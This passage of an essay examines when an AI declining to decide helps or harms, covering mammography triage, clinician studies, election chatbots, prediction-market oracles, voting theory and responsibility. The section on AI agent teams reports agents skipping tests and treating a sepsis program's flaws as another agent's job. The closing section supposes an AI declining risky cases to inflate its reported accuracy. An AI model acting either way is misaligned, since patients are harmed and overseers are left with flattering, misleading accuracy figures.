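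All three systems sort scans by the AI's own risk score. In Germany, the developers set the thresholds to tag about 60% of scans as normal regardless of who would read the rest, so a novice and a veteran received the same cases. Such thresholds may not suit a new hospital. When 12 sites in England's National Health Service ran Google's mammography system on current patients, the scans differed so much from the earlier test data that the threshold had to be reset, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

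Stricter sorting can save more work but makes screening rely more on the AI's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past examinations, in which radiologists would read only the scans that an AI rated high-risk. They would read about 70% less and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Since nobody used the system on those patients, the analysis can't show whether radiologists would have found more cancers in the high-risk scans if they had spent more time on each one.

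England launched a larger trial in November 2026, with plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### How people judge the cases an AI declines

Simulations of deferral usually assume that when an AI declines a case, doctors decide as they would without the AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these, and decided which of three treatments to give.

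Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For some clinicians, the AI gave a score for every disease. For others, it withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results for the diseases on which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction were:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
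| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to give a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

(The last two rows are shares of the patients who didn't need the treatment and of those who did.)

Deferring removed the unneeded treatments that the AI's wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians left more patients untreated than they did without AI. That increase was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, or that the diseases with scores came to mind more easily. Every clinician in the deferral group had first confirmed that when the AI defers, it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

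The effect seemed to depend on whether clinicians had used a decision-support tool in practice. When the AI deferred, the share of needed treatments missed rose by 13 percentage points among those who had not and by 2 points among those who had. The two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, and the study was too small to compare them reliably.

If the drop in accuracy is real, a deferral rule should use clinicians' accuracy after they learn that the AI has declined. Suppose that on some type of case the AI is right 58% of the time, and clinicians are right 62% of the time unassisted but 55% of the time after learning that the AI has declined. A rule based on their unassisted accuracy would hand the case over, even though they would then do worse than the AI.

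The loss could be greater on a board. If seven doctors vote independently and each one's accuracy falls from 62% to 55%, their majority's accuracy falls from about 75% to 61%. Their errors would probably also become correlated, because the same missing prediction would push all seven toward leaving the patient untreated. Withholding a recommendation can therefore act as an unintended public signal to the board.

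An earlier experiment was more encouraging. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used wildlife conservation data and varied what people learned about the cases on which an AI had deferred. People judged these cases considerably better when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The AI withheld either everything about a case or nothing, so people had no partial set of answers to misread. A tumor board might therefore do better if its AI withheld a whole assessment than if it left one line blank, though neither study compared the two.

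Declining can also change how people respond to later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions. One group's AI gave advice every time. The other group was told that its AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI displayed "No advice available" on two random decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice of the same quality.

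Among people who considered themselves financially expert, 53.3% switched to the recommended option if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the others, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgment. The experts may instead have grown tired of pointless corrections, because the AI that always advised recommended an alternative no better than a good first choice in the cases where the other AI abstained.

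The experiment mainly measured whether people accepted advice, and the advice was always sound. Greater acceptance helps someone who would otherwise ignore a good advisor, but it could do harm on a large board, as following the advice did in the Edinburgh committees of fifteen.

### Chatbots and elections

Voters ask chatbots when and where to vote, and whom to vote for. The local election office knows the correct answer to the first question, but the answer to the second depends partly on the voter's values.

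Chatbots often answer factual questions about voting when they should send people to the election office. Before the November 2026 American midterm elections, NPR reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the website. These figures measure accuracy on answered questions, so they don't show how many voters checked the answer elsewhere or missed a deadline because of it.

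An election office is almost never wrong about its own deadlines, so under the deferral rule, a chatbot that is right 86% of the time should clearly look up the office's current page or send the voter there.

Some leading chatbots now decline to endorse candidates. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a Stanford researcher describes asking GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional election in Florida. The model declined to recommend a candidate, explained what was on the ballot and offered to compare the parties' positions with the researcher's values. The researcher calls this a clear improvement on the year before, but objects that the model repeated candidates' claims without checking them against their records.

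That objection concerns facts, even though it came up in a conversation about endorsements. A chatbot can tell a voter whether a candidate voted for a housing bill, or whether a party's program matches the voter's stated positions. It can still decline to say how much housing should matter compared with defense, because that depends on the voter's values and has no factual answer.

Matching voters with parties can go badly wrong, however. The essay's author and Sho Miyazaki created 36,300 fictional voters during a Japanese election campaign and asked several models which party each should support. As one would hope, policy views affected the recommendations far more than gender or region did. But the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although several other parties held similar positions on the issues tested. The party's newspaper is free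 to read online, while major newspapers block AI systems, and the models often classified the party's site as independent journalism.

The Dutch data protection authority found a similar concentration when it tested four chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 2025. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. Both tests measured which parties the chatbots recommended, but neither tracked how real people voted.

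These results can't show that chatbots make election outcomes less accurate, because an election is not a common-interest vote. But a chatbot could give millions of voters the same mistaken match. A chatbot that declines to match voters with parties could refer them to a tool built for the purpose, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which compares a user's answers with the parties' positions. People used it more than 21 million times in 2021.

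### Settling prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if some event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, so someone must decide whether it happened. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether three language models could make that decision for 1,189 questions from the American exchange Kalshi. The models received the same search results and voted independently, with more confident votes counting for more.

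Together, the three models were right on 83.4% of questions, one percentage point better than the best single model. Letting them debate first reduced accuracy to about 76%, because some models switched from right answers to wrong ones that other models had given confidently. Kota therefore proposes that the system settle a question only when all three models agree with high confidence, and pass the rest to people. Under this rule, it would settle 47% of the questions with 97.9% accuracy.

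The 97.9% is again accuracy on answered cases. The overall figure implies that the models were right on about 71% of the questions they would pass on, so the handover helps if people get more than 71% of those questions right. If human referees were right on 95% of them, the models and referees together would be right about 96% of the time. Kota's data can't be used to estimate the referees' true accuracy, because the benchmark treats Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers, so Kalshi's staff would score 100% by definition.

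Some markets hand the decision over to a group of voters. Polymarket, another large exchange, uses a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. The proposal stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of between two hours and two days. About 1.5% of proposals lead to a dispute, and holders of UMA's digital token then vote. They commit to their votes in secret and reveal them afterwards, which keeps them from copying each other.

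Secret voting does not stop voters from copying a common source. Voters on the losing side lose money, so each has a reason to vote the way they expect the others to. If an AI had already published its answer, voters would have an obvious answer to agree on, even if their own evidence pointed the other way. An AI that passes a disputed question to such a vote may therefore do better to keep its answer private until the voting ends.

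Market systems also need a way to answer "too early", because people may ask for a ruling before the event is over. Passing the question to a referee would not help, because the referee would have no better information yet. In Kota's test, every market had already closed and the only possible outcomes were yes and no, so "too early" would always have been wrong. A high score on this test therefore does not show that the models can recognize a question that nobody can answer yet.

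## When silence only shifts responsibility

When an AI declines a case, someone else has to decide it, and that person may do worse than the AI would have done. Silence improves decisions only if

$$A_{\text{silent}} > A_{\text{advised}},$$

where $A_{\text{silent}}$ is the accuracy of the people who decide without the recommendation and $A_{\text{advised}}$ is their accuracy when they hear it. The silence test for advisors is the special case in which everyone follows the advice, so that $A_{\text{advised}}$ equals the AI's own accuracy.

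### One recipient or fifteen

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and the people it could advise are each right 65% of the time on their own.

| Who decides | Accuracy if they follow the AI | Accuracy if the AI is silent |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Three people, voting independently | 0.70 | 0.718 |
| Fifteen people, voting independently | 0.70 | 0.887 |
| Fifteen people who all rely on the same report | 0.70 | 0.65 |
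| Fifteen people who all abstain | 0.70 | 0.50 |

When the AI stays silent on 1,000 cases, leaving them to the single person causes about 50 extra mistakes, while leaving them to fifteen independent voters prevents about 187. The AI does the same thing in both situations, so no one can tell from its behavior alone whether its silence is useful.

A single person who uses advice sensibly never loses by hearing it, because she can always ignore it. Silence helps her only if she would use the advice badly, or if hearing it would stop her from examining the case herself. A group can lose by hearing advice even when every member responds sensibly, because obedient voting is an equilibrium, meaning that no member can expect to do better by voting differently when all the others follow the advice.

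The last row describes the worst outcome. *Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023) analyzes a voting procedure in which a lottery gives each option an even chance if nobody votes. Even fifteen members who are each right only 55% of the time would together be right 65% of the time if they all voted, but only 50% of the time if each left the question to the others. If the members know nothing, abstaining doesn't reduce accuracy, because their guesses would do no better than the lottery. But the group has then decided without any evidence, and someone needs to gather some.

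### Leaving the research to others

Like the shareholders in Malenko and Malenko's model, people have less reason to look for evidence when they expect others to settle the matter. Bandyopadhyay, Deb and colleagues (2024), in *The Swing Voter's Curse Revisited*, studied this with 315 students in Birmingham, mostly in groups of three and nine. Each student chose between a signal that was right 90% of the time and a weaker one, and then voted or abstained. A correct group decision was worth £10 to every member, and those who took the weaker signal kept an extra £3. In theory, a member who expects everyone to vote on their signals should take the better one only if

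$$(p_X-p_Y)\,P_{\text{piv}} \ge \frac{c}{M}.$$

Here $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the accuracies of the two signals, $P_{\text{piv}}$ is the probability that her vote is pivotal, $c$ is the £3 and $M$ is the £10.

Suppose the weaker signal is right 51% of the time. Someone who decides alone is always pivotal, so the better signal gains her 0.39, which exceeds its cost of 0.30. In a group of three whose other members have weaker signals, she is pivotal only half the time. Her gain falls to about 0.195, so she should take the weaker signal too. If all three do so, the group is right 51.5% of the time, although any one of them would have been right 90% of the time deciding alone.

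If she knows that her two colleagues will abstain, her vote is certain to decide the outcome, so the better signal is again worth acquiring. An AI can therefore encourage others to do the research by announcing its abstention early. If it waits until the last moment, they have no time to do it.

The students were more diligent than the theory predicted. When they could not see one another's signals, about 38% took the better signal, while the theory predicted less than 9%. When everyone could see what all the signals showed, significantly fewer took the better one, yet the groups were right more often and earned 16% to 17% more. Groups whose members chose what to reveal did about as well, and hardly anyone lied.

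Abstention explains part of the difference. Among students with the weaker signal, 22% abstained when they knew only their own signal, and 28% did when they also knew how many colleagues had the better signal. Only 9% abstained when they could see what every signal showed. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that these abstentions caused more of the harm than the secrecy itself. The harm depends on how weak the weaker signal is, since three members who are each right 80% of the time would together be right 89.6% of the time if they all voted. Sharing may also have helped directly, by letting members give the better signals more weight. An AI that has already shown its evidence to the board probably does less harm by abstaining than one that has withheld it.

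Getting outside advice can fail for the same reason. *Do Larger Committees make Better Majority Decisions with Costly Expert Information?* (Newman, 2023), a student paper from Warwick, models a committee that hears an expert only if a majority of its members each contribute to the cost. In one example, nine members are each right 55% of the time, the committee without the expert is right 62% of the time, and the expert is right 95% of the time. A person deciding alone would pay up to 40% of the value of a correct decision to hear the expert, but a committee member would never pay more than 9%, because her contribution is unlikely to be the one that completes the majority. Even at a lower price, nobody contributing is an equilibrium, since one contribution is not enough to hear the expert. If an AI passes a case to a board and suggests more tests, each doctor may likewise wait for a colleague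 to order them.

### Blame and the decisive vote

People may also leave a decision to others to avoid blame for it. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of six. Three members of each group voted publicly, one after another, on how to divide 30 points. An equal split gave everyone five points, and an unequal split gave each voter nine and everyone else one. One of the three members without a vote could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the voters.

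| Voters in groups that chose the unequal split | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| Cast the deciding vote for it | 2.12 |
| Voted for it earlier, without deciding the matter | 1.72 |
| Voted for it after it had already won | 0.86 |
| Voted for the equal split | 0.15 |

In the last row, a selfish voter who goes first can vote for the equal split and, if the other two outvote her, still receive nine points and lose almost nothing. Of the people who chose the unequal split when their own vote was decisive, about a fifth voted against it when they could leave the decision to a later voter.

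The extra blame for the deciding vote is less certain. The difference between 2.12 and 1.72 came mainly from cases where the last voter decided, and *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a thesis from Hamburg, failed to replicate it. In the thesis, punishment depended on how unkind a voter's choice was. Bartling and colleagues did not let anyone abstain, so their results do not show how much blame an abstainer would receive.

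People also behave worse when they think their own choice hardly matters. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money for agreeing to the killing of healthy mice. Falk and Szech (2017) describe the procedure in an earlier version with the same title. Of 252 participants, about half decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. The others decided in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. (The laboratory had planned to kill all the mice, so every refusal that counted saved one.)

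All the groups' mice died, but that alone is weak evidence, since eight people who each refuse the money with probability 0.7 would spare their mice only 6% of the time. The better evidence is that individuals took the money significantly more often in groups than alone, especially if they thought their choice was unlikely to be pivotal. A second experiment, in which people could keep €10 or give €15 to a children's cancer charity, had the same result. When people chose in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that someone before them had kept it.

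These participants stood to gain from the worse outcome, which cannot happen in a common-interest vote. Members of a real board can have similar private incentives, because reading a file takes effort and a mistake may bring a complaint.

A consensus rule can make it harder to leave the costly vote to others. In *The Value of Consensus*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) study this in committees whose members get a bonus for voting red. Under majority rule, between 20% and 26% of participants tended to encourage colleagues to vote blue while voting red themselves. Under the consensus rule, blue could win only if everyone gave up the bonus, and the estimated share fell to zero. The advantage depends on these private rewards. Breitmoser and Valasek note that earlier research without them found unanimity to be a poor way to combine evidence.

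### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can leave a problem to others too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

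With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Treating fewer patients saves money, so the gap partly reflects how the teams balanced the two goals, not just how well they programmed.

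The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it was missing patients. Even when an agent noticed the problem, it was less likely to fix it and more likely to treat it as another agent's job. The table shows how much more sepsis the other arrangements caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models. It also shows how much of that gain these differences in testing, discovering and fixing explain statistically.

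| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, which was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did telling programmers to report concerns to the manager. The manager could read the files but not edit them, which may be one reason reporting to it achieved so little.

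The evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap is suggestive. Another model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested and fixed the program, and the experimenters did not assign those behaviors at random. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviors explained the gap consistently for only one model. All the agents were Claude models. Still, the safety lead is a useful case for thinking about deferral, because it had both the duty and the means to act.

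### Does an abstainer share responsibility?

Suppose a board of ten doctors chooses the wrong treatment after nine vote and one abstains. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) compares two ways of deciding who caused the result. On the standard view in economics and political science, a person's choice was a cause only if a different choice could have changed the outcome. The abstainer is a cause if the vote was 5 to 4, because her vote could have made it a tie, but not if it was 8 to 1.

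The philosophers Alvin Goldman and Richard Tuck reject this test. A police officer who shoots a robber has killed him, even if a second officer would have fired had the first missed. Goldman and Tuck count a vote as a cause if it belongs to a set of votes that was enough to win. If a candidate wins by 6,000 votes to 3,999, then 4,000 votes would have been enough, and Tuck gives each of the winner's voters a two-thirds chance of having been one of those 4,000. Someone who abstained is not in any such set.

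In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees use a broader test of causation, which can count abstentions as causes. An action is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that action. On the board of ten, five votes for a treatment could still end in a tie, but five votes and an abstention guarantee that the treatment wins. The abstainer therefore helped cause the result even if the vote was 8 to 1.

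According to Braham and van Hees, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she helped cause it, is capable of moral judgment, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A doctor with good evidence against the treatment had such an alternative, since she could have voted against it. A doctor with no evidence could not tell which vote would contribute to a mistake, so there is much less reason to blame her. Braham and van Hees likewise hold people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida and New Hampshire in 2000 partly responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because voting for Al Gore would have made it less likely.

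Other philosophers ask whether voting is a duty. Maskivker (2021), in *Voting as a Duty of Common Pursuit*, argues that voting helps one's fellow citizens, which would make an informed person's abstention a failure to help. Jason Brennan argues that people who would vote badly have a duty to abstain, because bad voting harms others. González-Ricoy, in *Depoliticising the Polls*, replies that citizens disagree on moral grounds about what counts as voting badly. This objection has less force on a common-interest vote, where a correct answer exists. On such a vote, the two duties are fairly compatible, since members should vote if their evidence would help the group and abstain if it would not.

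### Can a group leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group can reach a decision for which no member is responsible. Suppose three doctors will operate only if the tumor is removable, the heart is strong enough and the cancer has not spread. Each doctor doubts a different condition, so each opposes the operation. But if they vote on the conditions separately, each condition passes two to one, and the operation goes ahead against the judgment of all three.

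Braham and van Hees reply that each doctor could have voted "no" on a condition she believed was met, to prevent the operation. They consider such strategic voting a reasonable alternative, so the doctors remain responsible. This reply works less well for an AI member whose designers require it to report its honest estimate on every question.

Braham and van Hees also prove that a group with at least three possible outcomes faces one of two problems unless one person can force any outcome. Either some outcomes have a feature for which nobody is responsible, or members are sometimes responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees prefer the second problem, even though it makes blame harder to divide fairly.

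Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter definition, under which someone is responsible for an outcome only if they could at some point have prevented it whatever the others did. In their example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result alone, so none is responsible. The dean is responsible for every outcome, including those the committee chose, because the dean could have decided otherwise at the start.

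An AI that could decide a case but passes it to a board is in the dean's position, except that the AI may not be a moral agent. If it isn't, responsibility would have to fall on the people who chose when it should pass cases on. Naumov and Tao prove that somebody is always responsible only if every path the decision can take reaches a point where a single agent can settle it either way. There is such a point when the AI passes the case to a named doctor, but not when it passes the case to a vote.

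The opposite problem arises when several people are responsible at once and each can blame the others. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that when two agents act in turn and each sees what the other has done, the only way to rule this out is to let one of them control the decision from the start. Giving one doctor control makes blame clear, but the decision is then far less accurate than a vote of fifteen independent doctors. A hospital can let the board vote and still make one person answerable for checking that the board had the evidence it needed.

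### The right to decide

An AI might also have a duty to stay silent because the decision belongs to the people it advises. Suppose seven neighbors who own a building must choose between two roof repairs, only one of which will stop a leak. Each neighbor is right 65% of the time, and an AI is right 85% of the time. If they would all follow the AI's advice, its silence lowers the accuracy of their majority vote from 85% to 80%.

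Voters might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to decide for themselves. If they follow every recommendation, they still cast the votes, but the AI determines the outcome. Braham and van Hees suggest that taking responsibility for decisions may have value of its own, perhaps because it develops a person's character. A right to decide also normally includes the right to make mistakes. If people kept the right to decide only while they were more accurate than the best available machine, they would gradually lose it as AI improved.

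The reply is that the neighbors still decide the vote after the AI advises them. They can ignore the advice, and their right to decide surely includes the right to ask whom they like. An AI that refuses to answer in order to protect their independence has chosen for them what they may know. If they want to decide alone, they can agree not to consult it.

The reply is even stronger when the people who decide do not bear the consequences. Doctors on a tumor board may value their independence, but the patient has not agreed to a five-point loss of accuracy to protect it. A right to decide can therefore justify silence mainly when those who hold it have asked for silence and accept the consequences themselves. Even then, the AI could often offer evidence without a recommendation, or wait to give one until they have recorded their own views.

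### Signs of a useful deferral

A hospital can check whether its AI is passing cases to people who are able to decide them, starting with what those people know. Naumov and Tao discuss a game in which Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. Bob has a winning choice, but it would be unfair to blame him for missing it. A doctor who receives a difficult case without the scans, or without the AI's reason for declining it, is in a similar position. The handover is more promising if she has evidence the AI lacked, such as her own examination of the patient.

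If an AI sends one doctor 60 difficult cases during a four-hour shift, she has four minutes for each. Her accuracy on unhurried cases is a poor predictor of how well she will decide these. A growing queue is a sign that the AI's threshold no longer suits the staff available.

The recipient also needs authority to act on what she finds. A reviewer who can add a comment but cannot stop the treatment is like the manager in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, who could read the files but not change them. The hospital can count how often recipients change the outcome, and check whether they have to justify a change but not an approval.

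Finally, the hospital should track the accuracy of all final decisions, including cases the AI declined. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of 800 easier cases and would be right on 65% of 200 harder ones, for a total of 89%. If it passes the harder cases to a busy doctor who is right on 60% of them, the AI's reported accuracy rises from 89% to 95%, but the accuracy of all final decisions falls to 88%.

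The hospital can detect such a loss by having the AI record an answer to every case it declines, hiding that answer until the doctor has decided, and comparing both with later test results. The hospital can also check which cases the AI declines. Bartling and colleagues identified blame-avoiding voters by comparing their choices when their vote was decisive with their choices when they could pass the decision on. If the AI mostly declines cases where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, and doctors do no better on those cases than its hidden answers, the handovers protect the AI's owner without helping patients.
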